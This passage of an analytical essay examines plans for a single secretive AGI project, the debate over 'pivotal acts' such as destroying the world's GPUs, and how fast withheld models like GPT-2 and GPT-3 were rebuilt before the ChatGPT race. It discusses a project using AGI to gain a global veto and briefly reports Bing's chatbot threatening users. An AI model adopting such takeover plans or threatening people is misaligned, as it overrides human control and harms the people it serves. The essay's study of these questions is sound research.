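The year also has to begin with a system far more powerful than anything other developers have. If AI improves gradually, a stolen model may be only slightly better than the thief's own. The project would lose part of its lead, but the thief would gain few new capabilities.

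How easily a thief can remove the safety measures depends on what they are. If the developers keep a system weak by running it on a small number of computers, a thief with more computers can undo this in an afternoon. In the discussion below *Two clarifications*, MIRI said it preferred a system that would not try to solve problems its developers did not want solved. A thief might need considerable skill to change that, but would have a working copy to experiment on and would not have to keep the result safe.

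The thief also needs somewhere to run the system. In 2017 MIRI did not know whether a small startup could afford to build AGI or whether it would take a large multinational effort. If running the system takes a big data centre, most people who download the code could not run it. The danger would then come from the governments and companies that own such data centres, so a public leak is less certain to end in disaster than Yudkowsky claimed. His fear of rival states is still a good reason for secrecy.

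To see how the third premise could affect a lead, suppose an AGI takes 1,000 researcher-years to develop and a rival with 200 researchers is about to start. The research would take the rival five years, or six months if learning the key ideas cut the labour to a tenth. But leaked ideas do much less to shorten the time it takes to buy chips, build a data centre and train the system. If those steps take a year, the rival still needs at least that long.

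The value of keeping an idea secret also depends on how soon somebody else would have it. Yudkowsky complained that in a laboratory with weak closure, somebody always says that another team will probably publish a similar idea in six months. If that is usually true, hiding one idea gains the project about six months. Hiding four could gain two years if rivals have to find each idea before they can look for the next, but closer to six months if they can search for all four at once. The memo does not discuss which is more likely.

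The last premise is convincing when many groups have the system and less so when only one does. A government that steals code from a project famous for its caution also learns that the project considers the code deadly, and might decide not to use it. Two governments that have stolen it are in a worse position, because each has to wonder whether the other will be as careful.

A small leak might therefore end the project's lead without destroying the world. That could still defeat the plan, since the project needs the lead for its safety work.

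Secrecy also creates safety risks. The commenter CronoDAS objected that it leads to groupthink, and that each additional person who understands the work might notice that the team is about to do something stupid. Wei Dai had worried in 2004 that a small team would not recognise its own safety problems. Yudkowsky's rule that people should see only what they need makes this worse, because even colleagues may not know enough to find a mistake. He also expected developers to have only one chance to align a dangerous system, so they could not learn from a mistake that an outsider could have caught.

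### Who controls the system afterwards

Yudkowsky expected the project to keep its monopoly after the pivotal act. The first task-directed AGI would be far weaker than a true superintelligence and could not defend anyone against one. Its operators would barely be able to keep it safe even with constant supervision. They would have to watch any other AGI project too closely to allow it much freedom. If they wanted more work from AGI, it would be simpler and safer to give the extra tasks to their existing system.

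This would give them a veto over everything people might do with AGI, including running human minds as software. Yudkowsky thought a bad veto could permanently destroy most of the value of the future. One outcome he considered plausibly much worse than extinction was a universe where 99.9 per cent of thinking beings have no civil rights because somebody on Earth once decided that minds running on computers weren't people.

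Mitchell Porter objected in a comment on Yudkowsky's memo that the plan amounted to taking over the world and deciding later what to do with it. He argued that anyone who could stop all other AGI projects would become a kind of world government and would be tempted to use that power for other things. He also doubted that the arrangement would be stable, since people can build computers without the chips the operators were watching for. Porter wanted researchers to work out how to give an AI humanity's considered values before AGI arrived, and then to tell everyone, so that whoever built AGI first would already know what to do with it.

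Bensinger agreed that spreading knowledge of alignment would probably help, but he thought Porter's theory would almost certainly not be ready in time. People would then need a way to survive the period when they could build AGI but could not yet give it humanity's values. He disliked the phrase "taking over the world" because it suggests a fight over scarce resources. He thought somebody had to act to keep everyone from dying, and that the universe would then have more than enough for everyone.

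This gives somebody a reason to act, but it does little to protect people from the operators. Bensinger acknowledged serious moral hazards and shared Porter's pessimism about any group that would give in to temptation. The plan's main protection is choosing the right people at the start. The memo's disk-erasure rule limits the board's power by giving more to the technical leaders, but provides no similar check on them.

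### The deadlines in *AGI Ruin*

Yudkowsky published *AGI Ruin* in June 2022, a few days after the memo appeared. It explains why a careful project could not simply build a safe AGI and leave everyone else alone. He expected five other actors to catch up within about two years, but in his examples the delay is shorter. Facebook's AI laboratory destroys the world six months after the careful project builds its AGI, or, if somebody stops Facebook, an open-source group destroys it after a year.

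Elsewhere he gave a best case in which only a few actors have AGI for three months to two years. He did not derive any of these figures from data, and the Facebook example is more an illustration than a forecast. But the figures fit badly with the 2017 memo. A project that needs a year of safety work and has a rival six months behind will fail even if its secrecy is perfect. Secrecy can stop the rival from copying the project's work, but the rival may build AGI independently.

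Yudkowsky thought an agreement among the leading developers could only delay the problem. Chips and algorithms would keep improving, so weaker and weaker groups would become able to build AGI unless progress in both hardware and software stopped completely. He concluded that the first developers had to use their system for a pivotal act while they were still few.

He also denied that a weak and obviously safe AI could do this. If an act is easy enough for a weak AI, he argued, people could probably do it now without AI. If they can't, the act needs a powerful system, which is dangerous unless its developers have aligned it. His example of a system too weak to help was a sponge, which is perfectly safe but would not stop Facebook. He made the same objection to a proposal to have GPT-4, then an unreleased OpenAI model, improve public debate by posting scientific arguments on Twitter.

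This argument assumes that when AI is more advanced, people will still be unable to do what they cannot do now. Governments could close laboratories or restrict chips without any help from AI. Yudkowsky ruled this out because too many powerful actors opposed it, but those actors might change their minds after seeing a frightening demonstration.

### Critch's objection and the replies

Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, had already argued along these lines in *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (April 2022). He agreed that AGI could cause human extinction and that an unsafe project would probably succeed eventually if the world let every AGI project continue, but he disagreed that the first project to build a safe AGI should use it to shut down the others by force. He argued that a company would probably develop other surprising abilities well before AGI and could demonstrate them to influential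 outsiders, who could then help to regulate the technology.

Critch thought humanity should have ways of destroying computer hardware in an emergency, such as an AGI loose on the internet. He objected to AGI developers planning to do it themselves. He expected most of the harm to come from the intention alone, in the years before any developer acted.

A project with this intention has to hire people who will accept a hostile attitude toward the rest of the world. Other institutions will not want to work with it. As it grows, its members will distrust colleagues whose opinions sound too much like outsiders' opinions. When the project has a powerful system, its members will feel pressure to use it before competitors can stop them or defend themselves. Meanwhile, employees who leave will tell other developers what the project intends. Those developers will fear for their property and even their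 physical safety, and will take greater risks to build AGI first.

In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, fear like this raises enmity, because losing is worse if the winner would destroy your laboratory. Unless the leader is very far ahead, doubling enmity halves the precautions it can take. The model shows why such a reaction from rivals would matter, but it does not prove that they would react this way.

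Critch's objection also applies to the project's own security. His follow-up, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), describes a chief executive whose AGI developers are willing to attack other companies for the greater good. The executive worries that one of them might walk out with a thumb drive and use an AGI against the company itself. Security screening may find spies, but it is less likely to find a sincere employee who later decides that the project has become the danger. In his memo, Yudkowsky even wants technical leaders who are ready to defy their own board.

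Wentworth argued against the alternative by asking why a demonstration of AI should move governments to act when they had not banned gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses or other pathogens more dangerous in order to study them. Governments had already had plenty of regulatory proposals and alarming demonstrations about that research. He added that it should have been an easier case than AI, because people know what a plague looks like and nobody makes a fortune from the research.

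This is good evidence that a frightening demonstration isn't always enough to make states act. One participant answered that an AI able to overthrow a government would threaten states more directly than dangerous viruses do, and so give them a stronger reason to act. Another replied that COVID-19 had greatly strained both the American and Chinese states, but neither participant could point to a close precedent.

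Critch answered that Wentworth was considering the act but not the effects of intending it. Wentworth replied that the two strategies had to be compared as wholes. He believed aiming to act alone made success many times more likely, even after allowing for other people's reactions, but he did not show how he reached this estimate.

His estimate also has to allow for what happens after the act. A commenter asked what the project would do once it had melted the world's GPUs, since every government would consider it an enemy and countries would rebuild their chip factories. The commenter argued that the project would need an AI that could defeat all their armed forces, which might not be much easier to make safe than a Sovereign. Wentworth agreed that destroying the chips once would not be a pivotal act unless something also prevented people from making more. As rough examples, he suggested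 propaganda by an AGI, or tiny machines that keep destroying GPUs and are very hard to eradicate.

An engineer in the same discussion doubted that a project could act quickly or secretly enough. Even a brilliant AI would have to build and test new machines, and ordinary electronic parts took 12 to 15 weeks to arrive. During the chip shortage, some took a year or more. Competitors would notice the factory, and technicians would talk about it in bars. A project with a two-year lead that had spent one year on safety could lose the other year waiting for a single order of parts. Yudkowsky expected a powerful AI to avoid much of this by ordering custom proteins from existing companies and using them to make its first tiny machines. Nobody had shown that this would work, so it is hard to say how much of the lead a pivotal act would use up.

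In his follow-up, Critch proposed a "pivotal process", in which many institutions would share the work. For example, several companies and states could make the internet much more secure and install devices that disable computers running rogue AI with an electromagnetic pulse. Each would build or operate a different part in its own territory. Critch thought the attempt would be safer than one laboratory's plan to act alone, partly because it would change the world piece by piece, but he did not predict that it would succeed.

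Yudkowsky replied that Critch's proposal sounded less frightening only because it was vague. Somebody would have to monitor every computer in the world and decide what to do about countries that refused. He asked who would control the weapons, and whether the resulting "global dictatorship" would stay friendly to its citizens. He wrote that he had chosen the example of burning all GPUs to be open about how frightening any adequate plan would be. Critch's proposal does need large-scale monitoring and force, but it would at least divide control among several states and companies, whereas Yudkowsky's would give a single project a veto.

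Bensinger was willing to consider pivotal processes but did not want people to treat pivotal acts as villainous. He argued that people should prepare for a pivotal act openly and well in advance, even if there were only a 10 per cent chance that humanity needed one. He also warned that every additional participant could slow the most careful project. A project that does nothing drastic is less likely to cause a disaster itself, but others may still cause one while it waits. He compared this to the American ban on unapproved COVID-19 tests early in the pandemic, which prevented some harm from bad tests but allowed much more from the lack of testing.

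Another participant traced the disagreement to different expectations about how AI would develop. People who expect a sudden jump in ability look for a single decisive act. Those who expect smoother progress put more hope in many small changes, such as persuading a fifth of AI developers each year to take safety seriously. Bensinger rejected this account of his reasons, saying he expected a jump because he thought AGI would be a different kind of system from the language models of 2022, not because he had a general preference for sudden change.

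Critch noted with relief that OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic (founded by former OpenAI employees) did not seem to believe in pivotal acts. Yudkowsky had found no adequate project in 2017, and in 2022 the leading laboratories did not appear to be trying to become one.

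## Withheld language models and how fast others rebuilt them, 2019–2022

OpenAI made the first well-known attempt to withhold a language model in February 2019, with GPT-2. The model was far too weak for a pivotal act, and OpenAI published much that a sealed project would have kept secret. But GPT-2 and its successor, GPT-3, let researchers measure how long other developers take to rebuild an AI system without its weights, which Yudkowsky had only been able to guess.

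### GPT-2 and staged release

GPT-2 learned to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from eight million web pages. Given an opening, it could write a page or more of coherent prose. On familiar subjects such as Brexit, about half of its attempts were reasonable. It sometimes made basic physical errors, such as describing fires burning under water.

OpenAI worried that people would use the model described in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) to write misleading news, impersonate others, and automate abuse, spam and phishing. It released a technical paper and a much smaller version of the model, but withheld the training data, the training code and the full model's weights. OpenAI knew that some researchers could reproduce the work, but hoped to limit how many did so at first and give the field time to discuss what it should publish.

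Some critics pointed out that Photoshop had already made fakes possible. *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*, published in The Gradient, answered that fakes had never been so easy to make and that people had never relied so much on social media for the truth.

At first OpenAI promised only to discuss the policy again in six months. According to MIT Technology Review, OpenAI switched to a "staged release" in May, publishing larger versions (those with more parameters, or weights) one at a time and studying the effects of each. The whole process took nine months.

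| Date in 2019 | Parameters | Share of full size |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million | 8% |
| May | 355 million | 23% |
| August | 774 million | 50% |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion | 100% |

Other groups had caught up well before OpenAI released the full GPT-2. OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up*, published with the August 2019 version, reported that the company had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated the model. The chip company NVIDIA had trained a version with 8.3 billion parameters, over five times the size of the one OpenAI was still withholding.

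Yet nobody had published a full-size model by then. Researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI built a similar system, GROVER, but withheld the large versions. AI21 Labs, an Israeli startup, released only a small version of its own text generator. Several competing groups had followed OpenAI's example, though no agreement required them to.

In August 2019, while OpenAI was still withholding the full 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2, two graduate students at Brown University posted their own copy. They had trained it on computers that Google lent to researchers. One of the two students later said that a high school student could do the same with NVIDIA's published code and enough money.

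OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model on 5 November 2019 (The Next Web, *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?*, 2019). In *GPT-2 1.5B release*, OpenAI acknowledged that larger models had come out since August, but said it wanted to complete the experiment. Its partners at Cornell University had asked people to rate the credibility of text from each version. The full model scored 6.91 out of 10, hardly more than the 6.72 for the version already public. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could retrain GPT-2 to write propaganda. OpenAI's own detector caught about 95 per cent of the full model's text, but OpenAI did not consider the detector accurate enough to use alone. The company had found no strong evidence of misuse, though it accepted that it could not see all misuse.

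Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later took the absence of harm as proof that the fear had been exaggerated. In *Our principles* (2026), he called it "a misplaced worry" but credited it with leading OpenAI to "iterative deployment", the policy of releasing gradually more capable systems so that society can adapt to each.

He is probably right about GPT-2, but a harmless model cannot show whether withholding a dangerous one would work. The speed of replication is more useful evidence. Within about six months, more than five groups had rebuilt the model without stealing anything. If GPT-2 had been the kind of system Yudkowsky feared, the outcome would have depended on every one of those groups being careful.

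A staged release also fails if the weights leak early. In 2022 Stability AI let people use its image generator, Stable Diffusion, on a hosted service. Somebody leaked the weights 12 days later, before the company had published them, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

### The Charter's promise to help a rival

OpenAI had prepared for such decisions in its 2018 Charter, a statement of principles. It wrote that it published most of its research but expected to publish less as safety and security concerns grew, though it would still share research on safety, policy and standards. Bostrom had drawn much the same distinction in 2016.

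The Charter also contained a promise that closely fits the single-project plan. OpenAI feared that the last stage of AGI development would become a race with no time for precautions, so it committed to stop competing with any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to AGI first, and to start helping it. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

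How much this promise would help depends on how many other projects there are. The race model of Armstrong and colleagues gives a rough estimate for bitter rivals who know each other's capabilities, with µ = 2 as in the earlier table. If there are two teams and the second withdraws, the chance of disaster falls from 42 per cent to zero. If there are five and the second withdraws, it falls from 67 to about 38 per cent, because the leader still has to stay ahead of the third team. If a team further back withdraws, the chance of disaster doesn't change. The promise is therefore most valuable when OpenAI is second and nobody else is close.

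It also requires OpenAI to know which project is leading, how close it is to AGI, and whether its members are careful enough to deserve help. A rival that kept its progress secret, as Yudkowsky wanted, would be hard to assess from outside. Desmarais (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing* that OpenAI's 2026 principles do not mention stepping aside for anyone.

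### GPT-3 behind an API

OpenAI described GPT-3 in a paper in May 2020. The model had 175 billion parameters, over a hundred times as many as GPT-2. The following month OpenAI began offering access through an API, and it later licensed the model to Microsoft.

The main reasons OpenAI gave for choosing an API included funding its work through sales and limiting misuse. VentureBeat's *OpenAI launches an API to commercialize its research* quotes the company as promising to cut off customers who used the model for harassment, spam or radicalisation. It could not have cut off people who had already downloaded the weights.

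OpenAI now faced the funding problem that Hanson had raised for the single-project plan. It needed income, so it sold access to GPT-3, and its customers showed the public what the model could do. Interest surged weeks after the paper came out, when people with access began posting their results on Twitter.

OpenAI had deliberately delayed publishing the GPT-3 paper. A senior employee told Toby Shevlane, for his Oxford thesis *The artefacts of intelligence*, that the model existed for a long time before the company published it. The employee played down the delay, saying "it's months, it doesn't really count", but described the strain of waiting while another laboratory might publish first. The staff also wrote the paper to avoid hype. Ben Cottier, a researcher at the think tank Rethink Priorities, quotes this account in *Drivers of large language model diffusion* and guesses that the model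 finished training in October 2019. Allowing three months for testing and writing, he estimates that the deliberate delay lasted about four months.

### Who built a comparable model, and when

Cottier's *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, published by Rethink Priorities in December 2022, traced how GPT-3's abilities spread. He called a model "GPT-3-like" if it predicted text as GPT-3 does, used all its weights for every prediction, and took at least 10²³ arithmetic operations to train. GPT-3 took about three times that many. The definition reflects training computation more than ability, so a few of the models that qualify were probably worse than GPT-3.

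His test for a replication was stricter. Developers had to train a model with the same architecture from scratch, and it had to score within 2 per cent of the original on the same benchmarks.

By September 2022 he had found 12 GPT-3-like models besides GPT-3. The table shows ten, leaving out a second model from DeepMind and an earlier one from Google. Most of the dates are his estimates of when training finished.

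| Model | Developer | Date | Months after GPT-3 paper | Compared with GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | DeepMind | Dec 2020 | 7 | Better |
| HyperCLOVA | Naver (South Korea) | May 2021 | 12 | Perhaps similar |
| Jurassic-1-Jumbo | AI21 Labs | June 2021 | 13 | Similar |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | Microsoft and NVIDIA | July 2021 | 14 | Better |
| Yuan 1.0 | Inspur (China) | July 2021 | 14 | Probably similar |
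| ERNIE 3.0 Titan | Baidu, with a state-backed laboratory | Sept 2021 | 16 | Probably similar |
| PaLM | Google | Nov 2021 | 18 | Better |
| OPT-175B | Meta | Jan 2022 | 20 | Similar or worse |
| BLOOM | BigScience, an international collaboration | July 2022 | 26 | Similar |
| GLM-130B | Tsinghua University and Zhipu AI | Aug 2022 | 27 | Probably better |

The seven months from the GPT-3 paper to Gopher understate OpenAI's lead, which began when the model was ready. If that was in October 2019, OpenAI had such a model to itself for about 14 months. A year of safety work, Yudkowsky's figure, would have left two months for a pivotal act.

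OpenAI would also have had trouble knowing when the two months were over. DeepMind published its Gopher paper in December 2021, a year after training the model, and Cottier attributes about nine months of that gap to deliberate delay. A leader that has to rely on rumours from other laboratories can easily think it is still ahead when it isn't, so a company in OpenAI's position could miss the moment at which it had promised to step aside.

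Withholding the weights worked much better against people outside these companies. No developer that built a GPT-3-like model before May 2022 made its weights widely available, so academics and small groups that wanted to study or alter one had to wait 23 months from the GPT-3 paper. Cottier was 85 per cent confident that every publicly known model of this kind came from an AI company with more than $10 million, or from a partnership that included one.

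All of these lags are history. Developers of open-weight models have since followed the leaders more closely.

### From the GPT-3 paper to OPT-175B

OPT-175B, which Meta's AI laboratory built to replicate GPT-3, ended the 23-month wait. The developers had considerable help from OpenAI's paper, which gave the architecture, the training process and the hyperparameters (settings that developers choose before training, such as how fast the weights change). Cottier estimates that knowing all the hyperparameters saves about 8 per cent of the computing cost of a replication.

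OpenAI had not explained the software it used to spread the training over many chips. Researchers at NVIDIA and elsewhere filled this gap in April 2021 with a paper and an improved version of Megatron-LM, a free program. Meta's team used the program but still had to write some of the code themselves, which Cottier thinks delayed them by only about two weeks.

They also had better chips. NVIDIA's A100 could be up to six times as efficient for this work as the older chips OpenAI had used. The whole project took 78 days, including 33 days of training. Cottier's estimates for the two models are:

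| | GPT-3 | OPT-175B |
|---|---|---|
| Computing cost of the final training run | $12 million | $1.7 million |
| All computing, including experiments | $49 million | $6 million |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |

Most of the 23 months therefore passed before Meta began. A company with its resources could probably have replicated GPT-3 sooner if it had made this a priority, but it would have paid more because the chips and software were worse then.

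According to *OPT* (2022), Meta released the model on 3 May 2022 under a non-commercial licence. Researchers had to apply for the largest version, OPT-175B. Cottier thought that about a thousand people might be eligible, so it was less open than a model that anyone can download.

It is doubtful that OPT equalled GPT-3. It scored about 2 per cent worse on average over 14 benchmarks, which only just met the standard for replication in Cottier's study. Readers of the study told Cottier that people who had used both models found OPT much worse in practice. He replied that if he were starting again, he would probably not count it as a successful replication. On that view, nobody had strictly replicated GPT-3 by the end of 2022, although several developers had built better models by changing the design. The lack of a strict replication matters less for the single-project plan, because a rival needs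 only an equally powerful system.

### What slowed the others down, and what helped them

Cottier ranked the cost of computing power as the largest obstacle, followed by a shortage of skilled engineers. Ideas and data mattered less because developers published most of their ideas, and data cost much less than computing power.

Skill also affects how much computing a team has to buy. GPT-3 took 3.14 × 10²³ operations to train. A single A100 chip working at its peak speed would need about 280,000 hours for this, which in 2022 cost $820,000 at Google's rental price. But no team reaches peak speed, and every team has to pay for experiments and failed runs. Cottier's model of the total comes to

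cost = $820,000 × K × D / U.

U is the share of peak speed that the team achieves. K is the team's total computing divided by the computing the final run needs. D is the price the team pays as a share of the rental price. A leading laboratory with its own chips might have U = 0.5, K = 2 and D = 0.3, and spend about $1 million. A less experienced team that rents its chips might have U = 0.3, K = 5 and D = 0.63, and spend $8.6 million on the same result.

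EleutherAI, a volunteer collective founded to replicate GPT-3, shows how far published work could take a group with almost no money. The cloud company CoreWeave gave the group free computing time because it wanted someone to test its hardware. EleutherAI copied GPT-3's hyperparameters, which Cottier thinks saved it about a month, and used NVIDIA's free software. In early 2022 it finished a 20-billion-parameter model that was clearly worse than GPT-3. One of the main developers thought the group could probably have replicated GPT-3 if CoreWeave had offered more chips.

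Cottier ranked publicity about GPT-3 as what helped developers most, followed by free computing time like this and then open software. Google and DeepMind already had the chips, data and engineers they needed, but they didn't know that a much larger language model would be so much more useful. A safety researcher at DeepMind told Cottier that his colleagues had already begun building larger models, but that GPT-3 "did add an organizational push".

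A developer that protects only its weights can still speed up its rivals if they learn that the model exists. Cottier guessed that knowing about GPT-3 brought forward the work at Google and DeepMind by six months, with a 90 per cent range of one to 18 months. If OpenAI had kept the model's existence secret, its 14-month lead might have been 20 months. On Yudkowsky's figures, a careful project would then have had eight months for a pivotal act instead of two.

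In 2017, Yudkowsky complained about researchers who expected a hidden idea to stay hidden for six months. They may have been about right in this case, but six months would have been a large addition to the lead.

All of these estimates are uncertain. Cottier studied nine models in detail, all of the same kind, and many of his figures could be off by several times. He could count only models that somebody had made public, so he may have missed secret ones. He found no case of theft or a leak helping anyone build a GPT-3-like model, so his study is weak evidence about how well Yudkowsky's security rules would work.

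### Google and LaMDA

In May 2021 Google showed LaMDA, a model designed for open-ended conversation, and warned that such models can repeat the prejudice, hateful language and misleading information in their training data. It published a research paper about LaMDA and let a limited number of people try it in a restricted app from August 2022, but did not open a general chatbot to the public. In December 2022 Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, told employees that mistakes would damage Google's reputation more than a small startup's, because people trust the answers they get from Google.

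These were an established company's reasons for caution and had little to do with keeping a lead until AGI was safe. A newer company with less to lose could weigh them differently. Anthropic also held back its chatbot, Claude, in 2022. By that autumn several companies could have offered the public a capable chatbot, and a release by any one of them would show everybody what such systems could do.

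## The launch of ChatGPT and the race that followed, 2022–2024

On 30 November 2022 OpenAI released a chatbot called ChatGPT to the public for free, describing the release as a research preview. OpenAI (2022) asked users for feedback on problems it did not yet know about, and offered them a chance to win up to $500 in API credits for sending it.

The chatbot ran on a model from the GPT-3.5 series, which had finished training in early 2022. OpenAI's API customers were already using models from this series. OpenAI's main addition was to train the model in conversation, using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People first wrote sample conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, and the model learned to imitate them. They then ranked several answers to the same message. OpenAI used the rankings to train a second model to predict which answers people would prefer,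 and adjusted the chatbot so that its answers scored better.

OpenAI compared ChatGPT with an earlier model, InstructGPT, using a trick question about Christopher Columbus coming to the United States in 2015. InstructGPT wrote that he was very excited to be there, while ChatGPT replied that he had died in 1506. OpenAI warned that ChatGPT still gave wrong answers that sounded right, and that training it to be more cautious made it decline questions it could have answered.

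### Why OpenAI launched it, and what it expected

OpenAI presented ChatGPT as the next step in its policy of iterative deployment, but competition probably mattered too. According to a press account quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2025), OpenAI changed course in November 2022, after alternatives had failed to catch on inside the company and tools such as Stable Diffusion had set off a boom in AI products. If so, OpenAI was itself reacting to another company's release.

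OpenAI did not expect much from ChatGPT. Some employees ran a betting pool on how many people would use it in the first week, and the highest guess was 100,000, according to a report in The Atlantic that Willison (2023) quotes. Many others, including some who worked on safety, did not notice the launch. AIwire's *OpenAI’s New GPT-3.5 Chatbot Can Rhyme like Snoop Dogg* (2022) reported on 6 December that ChatGPT already had more than a million users. John Schulman, one of its makers, later said he had expected it to gain a following but not to become so popular with the general public.

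People who had worked on this technology for years underestimated demand by a factor of at least ten. Their competitors probably had no better estimate.

### How other companies responded

Google's management declared a "code red", according to Quartz's *ChatGPT changed the world* (2025). In February 2023 Google announced its own chatbot, Bard. In a promotional demonstration, Bard wrongly credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the first pictures of a planet outside the solar system. Google's parent company, Alphabet, lost $100 billion of its market value in one day, according to the website Brain Drip. Jeff Dean had warned Google's employees about this kind of damage about two months earlier. Google opened Bard to users in March anyway, and in April it merged its two AI laboratories into one, Google DeepMind.

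Google responded to ChatGPT with Bard, which at first ran on LaMDA, a model Google had demonstrated in May 2021 and held back for 21 months. ChatGPT's launch changed what companies were willing to release before it had any effect on what they could build.

Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, put in about $10 billion more, and in February 2023 it added a chatbot to its search engine, Bing. *Fundamentals of Generative Large Language Models and Perspectives in Cyber-Defense* (2023) notes that the two companies later revealed that the chatbot ran on GPT-4. The public had therefore been using GPT-4 about five weeks before OpenAI announced it. The chatbot threatened some users. The blogger Scott Alexander suggested an explanation, which he called total guesswork, in Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*: OpenAI had given Microsoft a rough draft of GPT-4, and Microsoft had skipped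 much of the further training that OpenAI would have done.

China's large technology companies also hurried to build chatbots. Former DeepMind and Meta researchers founded Mistral in Paris in April 2023, and Elon Musk announced his AI company, xAI, that July. In September Amazon agreed to invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic.

Sarah Myers West, managing director of the policy research organisation AI Now Institute, called the competition "a race to the bottom". In the institute's *What the OpenAI drama means for AI progress and safety*, she worried that companies were releasing products before anyone fully understood how they behaved or how people might misuse them.

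### From a launch to a race

Google already knew that a language model could hold a conversation, but it learned from ChatGPT's launch that a million people would sign up within five days for a chatbot that made obvious mistakes. Companies with no such model found out both that somebody could build one and that customers wanted it. Cottier ranked publicity as the factor that most helped other developers after GPT-3, and ChatGPT reached far more people than GPT-3 had.

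Investment followed ChatGPT's launch. Microsoft's $10 billion investment in OpenAI was about 200 times Cottier's estimate of GPT-3's computing costs. Investors who had missed the chance to back OpenAI could fund one of its competitors, and large companies could pay to develop their own models.

Managers then move people and computers to the new product. After GPT-3, Dean urged Google to pool the computing power of its separate language projects and train one very large model. Google's leaders, who controlled the budget, did not agree until ChatGPT frightened them two years later.

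Public access also lets competitors collect the chatbot's answers and train their own models on them, a technique called distillation. Paul Christiano thought ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had trained it only on examples of good dialogue. If he was right, anyone with an account could gather much of the necessary training material by asking ChatGPT questions.

Each rival's launch then puts the same pressure on the first developer. By late 2025, according to Quartz, the lead had changed hands repeatedly.

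### GPT-4 and the end of published methods

As OpenAI gave more people access to its models, it published less about how it made them. It announced GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. The model scored in around the top 10 per cent of test takers on a simulated bar exam, while GPT-3.5 had scored in around the bottom 10 per cent. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives results on dozens of tests but leaves out the model's size, the hardware, the amount of computing, the training method and how OpenAI assembled the training data. OpenAI cited "the competitive landscape" and the safety implications of large models as its reasons.

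| Model | Weights | Methods | Who could use it at first |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (February 2019) | Small version published | Paper, without the data or training code | Anyone, but only the small version |
| GPT-3 (2020) | Private | Paper with architecture and training settings | API customers |
| ChatGPT (November 2022) | Private | Outline of the training steps | Anyone with an account |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | Private | Almost nothing | Paying customers and Bing users |

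Meta and EleutherAI had copied their training settings from the GPT-3 paper, but they could not do this with GPT-4. Outsiders had to estimate its details from rumours and arithmetic. *Fundamentals of Generative Large Language Models*, for example, calculates that at one possible size the model would have needed about 28 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) of training text, while the largest dataset that any developer had reported was 1.4 trillion.

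The report did disclose that OpenAI had used much smaller models, trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power, to predict GPT-4's final accuracy at guessing the next word. This was very useful to competitors, because a company deciding whether to spend a fortune on a training run now knew that it could forecast part of the result cheaply.

OpenAI's new secrecy protected much less than the closure Yudkowsky wanted would have. OpenAI hid its methods but sold access to the system, so competitors could see what they had to match. Hiding the methods probably slowed them somewhat, since each had to repeat experiments OpenAI had already done.

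Because of this secrecy, outside researchers could no longer check how OpenAI had built the model. OpenAI said it planned to give more technical details to third parties who could advise it on how to weigh competition and safety against the scientific value of openness.

### The forecasters' advice

OpenAI had considered whether launching GPT-4 would make the race worse. The *GPT-4 System Card*, its long account of the model's risks, calls this "acceleration risk". The company feared that racing would lower safety standards, spread bad norms and bring advanced AI sooner, and it cited this as one reason for spending six months on safety research and testing before the launch.

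OpenAI also recruited forecasters with good competition records and asked them how changes to the launch, including its timing, its publicity and the way OpenAI sold the model, would affect measurable signs of acceleration. They predicted that waiting another six months and making a quieter announcement than the one for GPT-3 would each reduce acceleration.

OpenAI did not wait another six months. Waiting would have delayed GPT-4's release until about September 2023, 13 months after the company began preparing for it in early August 2022. Those 13 months would have been close to the year of safety work that Yudkowsky thought a careful project would need. It is hard to say how much the delay would have achieved, because the system card does not give the size of the predicted benefit and OpenAI described its forecasting of acceleration as experimental.

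The advice about publicity had already failed once. OpenAI wrote that it had learned from recent launches that quiet announcements have limits, particularly when a new capability is easy to use. It did not name any of the launches, but ChatGPT fits the description. OpenAI had announced it so quietly that some of its own staff missed it, but users publicized it.

OpenAI also studied GPT-4's effect on other countries and concluded that it would most likely increase demand there for competing products. It listed factors that could further speed up AI development, including government innovation policies and the unwritten knowledge that scientists pass to one another. It also listed existing export-control agreements, although governments usually make them to slow the spread of a technology.

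### Anthropic's unreleased chatbot

Anthropic had a working version of Claude before OpenAI launched ChatGPT. According to NDTV, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in a February 2026 podcast that the company had held Claude back because he worried that a release would start an arms race and leave too little time to build such systems safely. He considered the race started once another company had released a chatbot, and Anthropic launched Claude in March 2023. He thought the delay had "probably" gained the world a few months and had probably lost Anthropic the lead in consumer AI.

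Helen Toner, who was then on OpenAI's board, praised this delay in a paper she wrote with Andrew Imbrie and Owen Daniels for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. CSET's *Decoding Intentions* (2023) asks how governments and companies can convince others that they mean what they say about AI. The proposed answer is the costly signal, a statement or action for which the sender pays a price if it does not keep its word. Toner and her colleagues describe four kinds:

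- With tied hands, the sender makes a public commitment that it would be embarrassing to break.
- With sunk costs, the sender pays at the start, for example by building a testing facility.
- With installment costs, the sender goes on paying in the future, for example by submitting to regular checks on its chips.
- With reducible costs, the sender pays at the start but may earn the money back, for example by developing AI models that are easier to interpret.

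"Decoding Intentions", a paper co-written by OpenAI board member Helen Toner, treated Anthropic's delay in releasing Claude as an installment cost, since the company gave up possible business for as long as it waited. The paper argued that Anthropic had shown it was willing to avoid the frantic corner-cutting that ChatGPT seemed to have caused. It judged the GPT-4 system card a less successful signal because ChatGPT's success four months earlier had overshadowed it. Sam Altman reportedly objected to the paper, which came out a few weeks before OpenAI's board dismissed him in November 2023 (he returned within days).

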